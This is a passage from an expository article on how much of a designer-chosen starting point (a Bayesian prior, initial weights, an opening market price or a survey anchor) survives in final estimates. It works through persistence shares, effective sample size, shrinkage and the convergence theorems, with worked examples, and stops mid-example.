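# How Designer-Chosen Priors Persist in Learned Systems and in Forecasts

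## What a designer-chosen starting point is, and how to measure what remains of it

Every estimate starts from some value, and usually a person picked it. A statistician picks a model's prior probabilities before adding the trial data. Engineers pick a neural network's initial weights, the operator of a prediction market picks the first price, and a survey writer picks the figures that appear in the questions. These people are all designers in the sense that they set a system's starting point before it takes in the data. The share of their choice that remains in the final answer ranges from almost none to all of it.

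Two analysts want to estimate the response rate of a new drug, meaning the share of patients who improve on it. Both see the same trial, in which 11 of 20 patients respond. The first analyst starts from a rate of 0.4, based on an older drug of the same type. The second starts from 0.7, based on a promising laboratory report. Each gives the starting rate the same weight as data from ten patients. The first analyst therefore adds 4 responders out of 10 imaginary patients to the trial's 11 out of 20, and reports 15/30, or 0.50. The second adds 7 out of 10 and reports 18/30, or 0.60. The trial narrows the gap between their estimates from 0.30 to 0.10, and the remaining gap is due entirely to their different starting rates.

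### Bayes' rule

Both analysts followed Bayes' rule, which comes from an essay by the British cleric Thomas Bayes that appeared after his death, in 1764. The prior is the probability that a person or system gives to a hypothesis before the evidence at issue comes in. The likelihood is the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. The posterior is the revised probability. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

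$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(H)\,P(E\mid H)}{P(H)\,P(E\mid H)+P(\text{not }H)\,P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives the example of J. Doe, a randomly chosen American who was alive on 1 January 2000. About 2.4 million of 275 million Americans died that year, so the prior probability that Doe died is 0.0087. Suppose we then learn that Doe was 75 or older. Some 57 per cent of those who died were in that age group, against 5.6 per cent of those who lived. Bayes’ theorem gives a posterior probability of 0.082 that Doe died.

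The same calculation is easier in odds, a probability divided by its complement. Posterior odds are prior odds times the likelihood ratio, here 0.57/0.056, or about 10. In log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), this multiplication becomes addition, so the contributions of independent pieces of evidence add up. Someone who ignored the mortality figures and began at even odds would apply the same factor of 10 and conclude that Doe had a 91 per cent chance of being dead. When people agree on the likelihoods, as they do here, any dispute over what the evidence means must come from their priors.

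In the drug trial, however, the response rate can be any number between 0 and 1, so each analyst's prior is a curve over the possible rates. For beta distributions, a common family of such curves, Bayes' rule amounts to counting imaginary patients as described above. The number of observations a prior counts for is its concentration, written κ. Both analysts used κ = 10.

Bayes' rule does not determine which prior to start from. Philosophers call the question of how to choose one the problem of the priors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, subjective Bayesians accept any prior whose probabilities are coherent with one another, while objective Bayesians say it must also be free of bias, which they take to require roughly even probabilities unless there is a reason for uneven ones.

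### Who sets the starting point, and who can see it

Each analyst wrote down an explicit prior and could defend it. Drug companies do this on a larger scale. Under *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, the company behind a trial should specify its full prior in the protocol and justify it there. The agency's reviewers can then read the prior and dispute it. One of the agency's examples is Rebyota, a treatment that prevents a gut infection from returning. Its phase 3 analysis used a Bayesian model to incorporate results from an earlier phase 2 trial, and the FDA approved the treatment in 2022.

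A default setting is also a prior, chosen by whoever wrote the software, and the person who relies on it may never have looked at it. Some defaults are easy to see. In JASP, the statistics program used in *A Tutorial on Conducting and Interpreting a Bayesian Independent T‐Test*, the comparison of two groups starts from a Cauchy distribution (a bell-like curve with heavy tails) of width 0.707, and a check box lets the user see how the result changes at other widths. Other defaults are easier to miss. *Dangers of the Defaults* (Smid and Winter, 2020) compares two programs for structural equation models, which psychologists use to relate questionnaire answers to underlying traits. For the average level of a measured variable, Mplus starts from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100,000, while blavaan starts from one with a standard deviation of 32. On a mathematics test with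 marks from 0 to 100, the Mplus prior puts nearly all its weight on impossible scores.

This hardly matters with plenty of data. With little data, the default can drive the result without the user's knowledge, and more studies have too little than one might think. An ordinary model with three traits and fifteen questions has 48 unknowns, so Smid and Winter count 100 participants as a very small sample. They object to habitually leaving defaults unchanged, not to defaults themselves, and the wide prior would suit house prices well enough. Liu, Williams and Hannig (2025) observe in *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* that psychologists seldom base their priors on anything they believe and mostly use default or mathematically convenient ones.

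A seeded value is a number that a system needs to start running, such as an initial weight in a neural network, an initial estimate of what an action is worth, or an opening price. Unlike a prior, it comes with no stated confidence. The first analyst's prior of 0.4 counted as much as data from ten patients, whereas how long an opening price of 0.4 lasts depends on the rule that moves it. Engineers and market operators choose these values. Traders can see an opening price, but users of a trained network rarely learn its initial weights.

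*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition of a prior. It counts a network's architecture, the scale of its initial weights and the rule for stopping training as priors, because a network with more weights than data points can fit the data in infinitely many ways, and something other than the data has to select among them. The paper argues that hand-designed models and neural networks both depend on priors, and that the difference is whether anyone has declared them. That seems right, though declaring a prior makes it easier to dispute without necessarily making it weaker.

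The last kind is the anchor, a number that someone sees before making a judgement and that shifts the judgement towards it. Suppose a survey designer asks whether the chance of some event by 2040 is above or below 10 per cent, a figure the designer chose, and then asks for a best estimate. Respondents can see the figure but may not notice its effect, which experimenters measure by showing different numbers to different groups. Someone who later reads only the average answer cannot see the anchor. The analysts meant their priors to count, but no rule of probability requires respondents to give an arbitrary number any weight.

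### Language models and prediction markets

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next piece, a word or part of a word. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are adjustable numbers, often billions of them. Engineers first set these at random. In pretraining, the network works through an enormous collection of text. At each position, a training program compares the network's probabilities with the piece that actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that piece more probable. The resulting base model continues text well but follows instructions unreliably. Developers usually train it next on example answers, and then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people mark the better answer in each pair, and developers use these comparisons to train a reward model that scores answers. The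 reward model typically also starts from a language model rather than from random weights. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to a reference model, usually a frozen copy of it from before RLHF. Each stage after pretraining therefore starts from weights that an earlier stage produced.

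A prediction market lets people trade contracts on future events. A typical contract pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it does not. A trader who thinks the event has a 70 per cent chance expects to gain by buying at 60 cents, and such purchases push the price up, so observers commonly read a price of 60 cents as a probability of about 60 per cent. This reading is approximate because fees and traders' limited money and appetite for risk can keep the price from matching their beliefs. In some markets buyers and sellers trade directly with each other, while others use an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and updates it by formula after each trade. The operator of an automated market maker has to choose an opening price, such as 50 cents, which is in effect the market's first forecast, and a liquidity parameter, b, which sets how much trading it takes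 to move the price.

### The persistence share

One question applies to a prior, a default, an opening price and an anchor alike. If the designer had started somewhere else and the data had been the same, how different would the answer be? Let s and s′ be two starting values and e and e′ the final estimates they lead to on the same data. Then

$$\text{persistence share}=\frac{e'-e}{s'-s}$$

For the two analysts, this share is (0.60 − 0.50)/(0.70 − 0.40), or one third. A share of 0 means the starting point no longer affects the answer, and a share of 1 means any change in the starting point changes the answer by the same amount.

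Dividing the prior's ten imaginary patients by the thirty patients, real and imaginary, behind the final estimate gives the same third. The FDA suggests this ratio as one way to describe a prior's influence. When the prior is weak, the ratio falls quickly as data accumulate. In *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026), where κ is 2, moving the starting mean from 0.1 to 0.9 shifts the estimate after 31 observations by less than 0.05.

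Economists have long had a similar measure. In *Measuring prior sensitivity and prior informativeness in large Bayesian models*, Müller (2012) used the derivative of the posterior mean with respect to the prior mean, which is the persistence share for a very small change in the starting point. For a single unknown, and for a particular way of shifting the prior, this derivative equals the posterior variance divided by the prior variance, so an analyst can calculate it without rerunning the analysis. Müller applied it to a model of the economy with 36 estimated parameters. For a parameter that governs how slowly wages adjust, the prior mean was 0.50, the posterior mean was 0.70 and the derivative was 0.43. But his measure of the prior's overall contribution, which runs from 0 to 1 and takes into account the priors on the other 35 parameters, was 0.75. In a model with many unknowns, the persistence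 share for one starting value can therefore greatly understate the influence of the designer's choices.

Whether a change in an estimate also changes a decision depends on the decision rule. In an example trial in *bayprior* (2026), a software package for building and checking priors, the data stay fixed while the prior's settings vary over a grid. The estimated efficacy ranges from 0.33 to 0.52, and the probability that it exceeds a 30 per cent threshold ranges from 0.71 to 1. *bayprior* concludes that the fine details of the prior do not drive the trial's result. That is reasonable if the decision requires only that efficacy is probably above the threshold, but a rule requiring 95 per cent certainty would pass the drug at one end of the grid and fail it at the other.

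### Dependence on the scale

The share depends on the scale in which one measures the two gaps. For the drug trial the choice makes little difference: in log-odds the analysts start 1.25 apart and end 0.41 apart, a share of 0.32 instead of 0.33. For yes-or-no hypotheses it can make an enormous one. Consider a medical test that gives the right result for 90 per cent of people with a disease and 90 per cent of people without it, so that a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 0.9/0.1, or 9. Three pairs of doctors, each pair with different starting probabilities, see one positive result:

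| Starting probabilities | Probabilities after the test | Share in probability | Share in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.10 | 0.083 and 0.50 | 4.6 | 1 |
| 0.10 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.90 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.50 and 0.90 | 0.90 and 0.988 | 0.22 | 1 |

The share is always exactly 1 in log-odds, because Bayes' rule adds the same amount to both doctors' log-odds and leaves the gap between them unchanged. In probability, the same evidence widens one gap more than fourfold and closes most of another. The share can therefore exceed 1, as Müller's derivative does whenever the posterior is more spread out than the prior. A long run of positive results would bring all six doctors near certainty, so the gaps between their probabilities would shrink almost to zero, while the gaps between their log-odds would stay the same.

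Whether probability or log-odds is the better scale depends on its use. A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient cares about the probability, but an insurer of rare disasters cares about the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million, which looks large only in log-odds. Theories of evidence differ in a similar way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayes' theorem, when two hypotheses predict the data equally well, measuring support by ratios gives them equal support, while measuring it by differences gives more support to the more probable hypothesis.

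Even a neutral starting point depends on the choice of scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayesian epistemology gives the example of a square whose side is known only to be between 1 and 4 centimetres long. If equal ranges of length are equally probable, the chance that the side is under 2 centimetres is 1/3. If equal ranges of area are equally probable, the chance is 1/5, because the area runs from 1 to 16 square centimetres and must be under 4. A designer who tries to assume nothing still has to choose between length and area. The FDA's draft warns of the same problem with so-called noninformative priors.

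### Persistence and accuracy

A high persistence share is not evidence of a bad starting point. Suppose the drug's true response rate is 0.4. The first analyst's estimate of 0.50 is off by 0.10, the second's 0.60 is off by 0.20, and the raw trial figure of 0.55 is off by 0.15. If the true rate is 0.7, the two analysts' errors swap and the raw figure is still off by 0.15. In both cases each prior has a persistence share of one third, but one makes the estimate more accurate than the raw figure and the other makes it less accurate. We cannot tell from the trial which prior helped, because 11 responders in 20 are almost equally probable at a rate of 0.4 and at 0.7.

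Müller regards dependence on the prior as "not a problem as such", because much of the point of a Bayesian analysis is to use earlier knowledge. In J. Doe's case, for example, the low starting probability came from a count of deaths, and the person who discarded it ended up at 91 per cent instead of 8. Dependence on the prior becomes a problem when the prior does not match the world. The usual guarantee is that Bayesian uncertainty ranges rarely exclude the truth in the long run, but Liu and colleagues show that this can fail when the analyst's prior differs from the process that generated the quantity.

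Trials in children show how hard it can be to decide what ought to persist. The FDA notes that if a company used its adult trial results at full weight as the prior for a trial in children, the adult data would often overwhelm the children's data, whatever the children's results were. It often suggests keeping the prior centred near the adult benefit but widening it, which lowers κ and therefore the persistence share. How far to lower κ depends on how closely the disease and the drug's effect in children resemble those in adults, which is more a question for doctors and pharmacologists than for statisticians.

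## How data outweigh a prior in a Bayesian model

The drug trial's persistence share of one third came from counting imaginary patients. That count follows from the shape of the beta distribution, and the same algebra gives the share for any beta prior and any amount of data.

### Beta and normal priors

Let θ be the unknown success rate. A beta prior with mean m and concentration κ gives each value of θ a density proportional to

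$$\theta^{\kappa m-1}(1-\theta)^{\kappa(1-m)-1}$$

Suppose n independent trials then produce s successes. The probability of that sequence, if the true rate is θ, is θ^s(1−θ)^(n−s). Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions, so the exponents add:

$$\theta^{\kappa m+s-1}(1-\theta)^{\kappa(1-m)+n-s-1}$$

This is another beta distribution, with concentration κ + n and mean

$$\frac{\kappa m+s}{\kappa+n}=\frac{\kappa}{\kappa+n}\,m+\frac{n}{\kappa+n}\cdot\frac{s}{n}$$

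The estimate is a weighted average of the starting mean and the observed rate. If a designer changes m and leaves κ and the data alone, the estimate moves by κ/(κ+n) times the change, so

$$\text{persistence share}=\frac{\kappa}{\kappa+n}$$

The prior's share does not depend on the number of successes, so surprising data reduce it no faster than expected data do, and an analyst can calculate it before the trial begins. The share is one half when n = κ, but reducing it to 5 per cent takes 19κ observations, and reducing it to 1 per cent takes 99κ. The two analysts in the drug trial, with κ = 10, would need 990 patients to reach 1 per cent.

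The result for a normal mean has the same form. Suppose the unknown is the average blood pressure of some group, single readings vary around it with known variance σ², and the prior is a normal distribution with mean μ₀ and variance τ². Bayes' rule weights each source of information by its precision, the reciprocal of its variance. The posterior mean after n readings with average ȳ is

$$\frac{\mu_0/\tau^2+n\bar y/\sigma^2}{1/\tau^2+n/\sigma^2}=\frac{\kappa\mu_0+n\bar y}{\kappa+n},\qquad \kappa=\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

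A prior is strong or weak only relative to a particular kind of data. If readings have a standard deviation of 15 and the prior has one of 5, then κ = 225/25 = 9, and the prior carries as much weight as data from nine patients. If a more precise instrument gave readings with a standard deviation of 5, the same prior would carry only as much weight as data from one patient.

### Effective sample size

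Statisticians call the number of observations that a prior is worth its effective sample size. For the beta and normal priors above, this is κ, but most models have no such obvious number. *Determining the Effective Sample Size of a Parametric Prior* (Morita, Thall and Peter Müller, 2008) gives a general definition. The method takes a second prior, with the same mean as the real one but almost no information, and updates it on some number of imaginary observations. The effective sample size is the number at which the updated distribution best matches the real prior in the curvature of its log density, which measures how sharply a distribution peaks. For a beta prior with mean 0.3 and κ = 10, the method gives 10, which equals κ as expected.

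A prior's effective sample size is most useful when data are scarce. With ten observations, Morita and colleagues consider an effective sample size of 1 reasonable, but say the prior dominates if the size is 20. By the formula above, the persistence share is 9 per cent in the first case and 67 per cent in the second.

One number for a whole model can mislead, however, because a reviewer who sees only that number can't tell whether part of the prior is too strong. Their main example is a trial of two cancer drugs in combination, planned for 60 patients. The prior as a whole carried as much information as data from 1.5 patients. The equivalent figures were 547 and 757 patients for the parts that described each drug on its own, and 0.01 for the part that described their interaction. They considered this appropriate because doctors had long experience with each drug and none with the pair. They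 add that if the single-drug figures had come from earlier trials of about 100 patients each, the doctor who supplied the prior ought to revise it.

Trial designers also work in reverse, choosing the effective sample size before the prior. *Bayesian Power‐Based Sample Size Determination for Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* compares three priors with means of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, each equivalent to two patients. A stronger prior can replace real patients, as in a trial of secukinumab for a chronic inflammatory disease of the spine that Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues (2019) describe in *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes*. A prior built from eight earlier trials let the investigators give placebo to only 6 patients, while 24 received the drug. Such a prior counts for fewer patients than the earlier trials enrolled, because response rates differ from trial to trial.

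Outside the standard models, methods for calculating a prior's effective sample size disagree. For normal data and one heavy-tailed prior, Morita and colleagues' method gives 150 observations and Neuenschwander and colleagues' newer method gives 60. The older method measures curvature at the prior's centre, where this prior peaks sharply, while the newer one averages curvature over the whole prior. The argument for the newer method is that adding N observations raises the expected effective sample size by exactly N, as it should. But for a heavy-tailed prior, neither number can simply replace κ in the formula. The prior has less influence the more the data conflict with it, so its share depends on the data observed.

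An effective sample size also measures only a prior's weight, so an inaccurate prior can count for as many patients as an accurate one. Wang, Zhang and Yin (2025), in *Effective sample size estimation based on concordance between p-value and posterior probability*, object that most methods ignore whether the prior agrees with the data and so treat every prior as beneficial.

### Replaying an experiment with other priors

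Rerunning the same data with different priors and scoring the answers can show whether a prior's persistence helps. Ergun, Wang and colleagues did this in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (November 2026). Testing an AI system on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks, can be expensive, so they tried to predict a system's success from at most 31 of its graded answers. Their program uses the beta update with κ = 2. It takes the starting mean from the same system's results on other public benchmarks or, when it has too few of these, from an overall average close to 0.5. They computed these means from about 17.7 million recorded responses.

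They tested the program on 79 system-benchmark pairs, with eight random seeds for each pair, for a total of 632 runs. In each run they drew the graded answers from half of the benchmark's items and scored predictions on the other half. They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower scores are better, and a program that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

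After 31 answers the prior keeps 2/33 of its weight, or 6.1 per cent, which is why moving the starting mean from 0.1 to 0.9 shifts the estimate by only about 0.048. This much is arithmetic and would hold for any data. The effect on accuracy had to come from the replay, in which Ergun and colleagues kept all the answers fixed and changed only the prior:

| Starting mean | κ | Share left after 31 answers | Average score, 0 to 31 answers | Score after 31 answers |
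|---|---|---|---|---|
| From public results | 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.2082 | 0.1744 |
| From public results | 1 | 3.1% | 0.2024 | 0.1743 |
| From public results | 2 | 6.1% | 0.2003 | 0.1742 |
| From public results | 8 | 20.5% | 0.2094 | 0.1759 |
| From public results | 32 | 50.8% | 0.2288 | 0.1919 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 6.1% | 0.2420 | 0.1751 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 6.1% | 0.2173 | 0.1746 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6.1% | 0.1996 | 0.1742 |
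| 0.75 | 2 | 6.1% | 0.2111 | 0.1742 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 6.1% | 0.2320 | 0.1744 |

At κ = 2, the choice of starting mean changes the final score by less than 0.001, but it matters much more earlier in the run. Over the whole run, a program that starts at 0.1 does hardly better than one that always answers 0.5. The means built from millions of responses did slightly worse on average than a starting mean of 0.5, perhaps partly because the program had to use the overall average for 46 of the 79 pairs.

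The success of κ = 2 over both 0.5 and 32 has a simple explanation. For a pair whose true success rate is θ, the expected squared error of the estimate is

$$\frac{\kappa^2(m-\theta)^2+n\,\theta(1-\theta)}{(\kappa+n)^2}$$

The first term in the numerator comes from starting in the wrong place, and the second from luck in which answers came up. A larger κ gives more weight to the first kind of error and less to the second. Setting the derivative with respect to κ to zero gives the best compromise:

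$$\kappa^*=\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{(m-\theta)^2}$$

The best κ does not depend on n. When κ is chosen for many pairs at once, its formula uses the average numerator and the average denominator.

The published scores are enough to estimate both averages. Because each outcome is 0 or 1, even someone who knew θ exactly would have an expected Brier score of θ(1−θ). Any error in the estimate adds its square, so the score before any answers, 0.253, is the sum of the two averages. Combining it with the score after 31 answers gives about 0.169 for the average of θ(1−θ) and 0.084 for the average squared error of the starting mean, a ratio of 2.0. With these two values, the expected final score for κ = 32 is 0.192, which matches the replay.

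With κ = 0.5, one success moves an estimate of 0.5 to 0.83, and by the formula the expected squared error after one answer is about 0.084, no better than before it. With κ = 2, the same success moves the estimate to 0.67, and the expected error falls to 0.056. After 31 answers, the expected error is about 0.005 for both settings. With κ = 32, the estimate barely moves at first, and after 31 answers just over half of its weight is still on the starting mean, giving an expected error of 0.023.

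These results don't show that κ = 2 is a good value in general. The team picked it after trying several candidates, and had repeatedly tuned its methods on the same 79 pairs, so ranking first in the table is weak evidence that κ = 2 would perform best on new pairs. If the starting means had been closer to the truth, with an average squared error of 0.01, the best κ would have been about 17.

### When a persisting prior lowers error

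The natural comparison is with no prior at all. The raw rate s/n has an expected squared error of θ(1−θ)/n, and a little algebra shows that the prior improves on it when

$$(m-\theta)^2<\theta(1-\theta)\left(\frac{2}{\kappa}+\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

In the drug trial, κ is 10 and n is 20. If the true response rate is 0.4, any starting mean within about 0.24 of it lowers the expected error. The first analyst's mean of 0.4 is within this margin, but the second's mean of 0.7 is not. With κ = 2, the margin would be 0.50, and both priors would lower the error. A weak prior is therefore usually safe for rates in the middle of the range, but much less so for rare events. If the true rate is 0.01, the margin at κ = 2 is only 0.10, so a starting mean of 0.5 raises the expected error.

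The right-hand side also shrinks as n grows, so more data never turn a harmful prior into a helpful one, although they make the harm small.

Hausser and Strimmer (2008), in *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator*, show how much a prior can harm estimates when there are many categories. They simulated samples of 10 to 10,000 observations from 1,000 categories and estimated the probability of each category. A common prior adds one imaginary observation to every category, which here makes κ = 1,000. This prior did very well even in small samples when the true probabilities were fairly even, but it did very badly, worse than the raw frequencies, when a few categories held nearly all the probability.

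A designer who does not know which situation applies can let the data set the weight. Statisticians call any method that pulls estimates towards a chosen target shrinkage. In Hausser and Strimmer's version, the weight on the target is

$$\lambda=\frac{\text{estimated sampling variance of the frequencies}}{\text{squared distance between the frequencies and the target}}$$

with both quantities summed over the categories and λ capped at 1. Since λ = κ/(κ+n), this amounts to choosing κ after seeing the data. In the drug trial, where the observed rate was 0.55, a target of 0.7 would get a weight of 0.58 and a target of 0.95 only 0.08. With just two categories these weights are rough, but with 1,000 the method performed well in all four of the situations that Hausser and Strimmer simulated.

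The idea goes back to a theorem that Willard James and Charles Stein published in 1961. Suppose we choose starting values for p unrelated quantities, then measure each quantity once, with normal errors of known variance σ². The James–Stein estimator moves every measurement towards its starting value. The weight on the starting values is (p−2)σ² divided by the sum of the squared gaps between measurements and starting values. If p is at least 3, the estimator has a lower expected total squared error than the raw measurements, whatever the true quantities and starting values are. With ten quantities and σ = 1, the starting values get half the weight if the squared gaps sum to 16, and a twentieth if they sum to 160. Badly chosen starting values therefore lose most of their influence and most of their benefit. The guarantee covers only the total error, so the error for a particular quantity can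 rise.

For proportions, by contrast, *Power Transformations of Relative Count Data as a Shrinkage Problem* (2022) points out that the raw frequencies are admissible under squared error, meaning that no other estimator does at least as well for every set of true probabilities and better for some. Shrinking a proportion therefore reduces the expected error only if the truth is not too far from the target.

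### What the convergence theorems guarantee

The share κ/(κ+n) goes to zero as n grows. Two families of theorems extend this to many models that have no simple κ.

Suppose two people have different priors about an endless sequence of observations, see the same data and update by Bayes' rule. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if neither person gives zero probability to anything the other considers possible, each is certain beforehand that the total variation distance between their forecasts will shrink to zero. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event, including events that depend on the whole future sequence. The condition about zero probabilities matters because someone who is certain that a coin lands heads 30 per cent of the time will never learn otherwise.

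Merging can be slow. QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Merging of Opinions* simulates a sceptic and an optimist who watch the same coin. Their beta priors have means of 0.11 and 0.89, both with a κ of 9, and the coin's true rate of heads is 0.65. After 600 flips the persistence share is 9/609, or 1.5 per cent, and their probabilities for the next flip differ by about 0.01. Yet the total variation distance between their posteriors is still 0.23, which is the difference between their probabilities that the coin's rate is below about 0.64.

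This is because both posteriors have become narrow. The gap between their means shrinks as 1/n, but their widths shrink only as 1/√n, so the ratio of gap to width also shrinks only as 1/√n. By the approximation in the lecture, reducing the distance to 0.05 would take about 14,000 flips. The prior can therefore have almost no effect on an estimate but still affect a fine judgement based on the same posterior.

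Strictly, Blackwell and Dubins's theorem does not cover this coin. It concerns what the two people expect, and each of them gave zero probability to a rate of exactly 0.65, as any smooth prior does. QuantEcon relies instead on the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which starts from a fixed true value. In its usual form the theorem requires independent observations, a model that contains the truth and has a fixed number of parameters, and a parameter that unlimited data would determine. The likelihood must also be smooth, and the prior density must be continuous and positive around the true value. The posterior then approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, the value that makes the data most probable. For a success rate,

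$$\text{posterior}\;\approx\;N\!\left(\frac{s}{n},\;\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}\right)$$

and the total variation distance between the two sides goes to zero. Neither m nor κ appears on the right. Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, proves a version that drops most of the smoothness requirements when the logarithms of the likelihood and the prior are both concave, which rules out separate peaks. *Online Bernstein-von Mises theorem* (2025) makes explicit that the prior disappears from the limit only under an added assumption, one that keeps its effect negligible as data accumulate.

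Data can also overwhelm a prior within a single observation, if that observation has enough parts. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Diffusion Priors Can Still Achieve Strong Inverse-Problem Performance*, reconstructed photographs of faces from noisy copies with many pixels missing. Their prior was an image generator trained only on bedrooms, and it still recovered the faces. In a simplified version of the problem, the prior covers M candidate images, none more than C times as probable as another. If the best candidate fits the picture better than the next by at least δ per measured value, the posterior probability of all the others together is at most

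$$C\,M\,e^{-\delta d}$$

where d is the number of measured values. The designer's preferences enter through C, which stays fixed while the exponential shrinks. But when a solid block of the picture was missing, Jia and colleagues found that the choice of prior mattered again.

That bound holds at a given d for anyone who knows C, M and δ. The theorems of Blackwell and Dubins and of Bernstein and von Mises describe limits, so they give no guarantee at any particular sample size. They hold the prior fixed as n grows without end, while an analyst has a fixed n and may have any prior. For example, a beta prior with κ = 100 million meets every condition of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem for a rate strictly between 0 and 1, but its persistence share is still 99 per cent after a million observations.

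*Stationary Point Constrained Inference via Diffeomorphisms* (2025) uses a finite-sample bound on the error of the normal approximation. The bound is of order p³/n, multiplied by a constant that depends on the problem, where p is the number of parameters and n is the sample size. Smid and Winter's questionnaire model has 48 unknowns and 100 participants, so p³ is about 110,000 and n is 100. The true error may be far below the bound, but the bound gives no reason to expect that a few hundred more participants would make the prior irrelevant.

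## When more data do not remove the prior

The theorems showing that a prior's influence fades as data accumulate hold only under certain conditions, such as independent observations and a prior that does not exclude the truth. When one of these conditions fails, part of the designer's choice can remain after any amount of data.

### A prior of zero

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a hypothesis with a prior of 0 has a posterior of 0 whatever the evidence. Evidence can, however, overcome a prior of one in a million. Six independent pieces of evidence, each ten times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, bring it to even odds, and six more bring it to a million to one in favour.

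Many analysts unintentionally give a hypothesis zero probability by limiting the range of a parameter. Suppose a third analyst of the drug trial believes that no drug of this type can help more than half of patients, and spreads the prior evenly from 0 to 0.5. The true response rate is 0.65. If 65 of the first 100 patients respond, the posterior mean is 0.486. After 650 responders in 1,000, it is 0.498. The posterior concentrates just below 0.5, so the analyst grows more certain of a wrong answer. If the prior had given rates above 0.5 a total probability of one in a thousand, data from about 300 patients would have moved nearly all the probability there.

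The usual advice is to reserve probabilities of 0 and 1 for matters of logic. The statistician Dennis Lindley named this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's 1650 plea to the Church of Scotland to think it possible that they might be mistaken.

### Parameters that the data cannot separate

Suppose a parcel sits on a scale whose zero may be off. Each reading is the parcel's weight w plus the scale's error e plus random noise. More readings average out the noise but show only the sum w + e. Statisticians call the sum identified, because unlimited data would determine it, and w and e individually non-identified.

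Suppose the priors for w and e are independent and normal, with means μ_w and μ_e and variances τ_w² and τ_e². Once the readings have settled on a sum S, the estimate of the parcel's weight is

$$\mu_w+\frac{\tau_w^2}{\tau_w^2+\tau_e^2}\,(S-\mu_w-\mu_e)$$

If the designer expects a 10 kg parcel and an error of 0, each with a standard deviation of 1 kg, and the readings settle at 12 kg, the estimates are 11 kg for the parcel and 1 kg for the error. The difference between the two estimates is still 10 kg, as it was in the prior. A designer who had expected a 12 kg parcel would have estimated 12 kg. The persistence share for the parcel's weight is therefore one half, and further readings cannot lower it.

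The data moved the estimate of the parcel's weight from 10 to 11 kg, even though they cannot determine that weight. As Dale Poirier explained in 1998, data revise beliefs about the identified quantity, and beliefs about anything else change only through the links specified in the prior. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (2021) divides the prior for a partially identified model into a prior on the identified parameter and a conditional prior on the parameter of interest given the identified one. The data revise only the first part, so the second stays as the designer wrote it.

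A technician who has just calibrated the scale might give its error a standard deviation of 0.1 kg. The share for the parcel's expected weight then falls to 1 per cent, but 99 per cent of any mistake in the assumed calibration passes into the estimate of the parcel's weight. The estimate therefore still depends on the designer's assumptions, now mainly about the scale rather than the parcel.

In some problems, the data can only narrow a quantity to a range. Suppose 80 per cent of the people in a survey answer a yes-or-no question, and half of those say yes. If q is the share of nonrespondents who would have said yes, the overall rate is 0.4 + 0.2q. A larger survey with the same response rate adds no information about q, so the data can only place the overall rate between 0.4 and 0.6. If the designer's prior for q is uniform from 0 to 1, the posterior for the overall rate ends up uniform from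 0.4 to 0.6. *On Bayesian Oracle Properties* (2015) describes an example by Moon and Schorfheide in which the limiting posterior is also uniform over an interval that never shrinks. In the survey, moving the prior mean of q from 0.3 to 0.7 moves the estimate from 0.46 to 0.54. The persistence share is therefore 0.2, which equals the share of people who did not answer.

*On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) derives the general result that, in the limit, the data only locate the region and the prior determines the probabilities inside it. The paper treats this as reasonable, in the tradition of Poirier, Gustafson, and Moon and Schorfheide, because a well-informed prior can improve the estimate. For example, a pollster who knows from follow-up interviews that non-responders resemble responders should use that knowledge.

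The alternative is to estimate the region itself. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) does this without any prior on the partially identified parameter, and *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) gives conditions under which the posterior converges on the true region. For the survey, the estimate would be "between 40 and 60 per cent". That answer does not depend on any assumption about q, but it leaves open whether a majority says yes.

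### Infinitely many parameters

A designer who worries about excluding the truth might choose a model flexible enough to fit any pattern, which requires infinitely many parameters. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed in 1986 that such a model can still converge to wrong answers.

Diaconis and Freedman considered an analyst who wants to estimate the centre of a symmetric distribution of unknown shape. The prior on shapes, a symmetrised Dirichlet process, comes arbitrarily close to every symmetric shape, but the designer has to build it around a particular curve, which in their example is a Cauchy curve. If no two measurements are equal, the posterior for the centre is the same as if the errors followed the Cauchy curve exactly, so the prior's flexibility about shape has no effect on the estimate of the centre.

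Suppose the true centre is 0, and each measurement lands very close to +3 or −3 with equal probability. With a Cauchy curve of width 1, the posterior favours the centre c that gives the lowest average of log(1 + (x − c)²) over the measurements x. That average is lowest at two points,

$$c=\pm\sqrt{3^2-1}\approx\pm2.83$$

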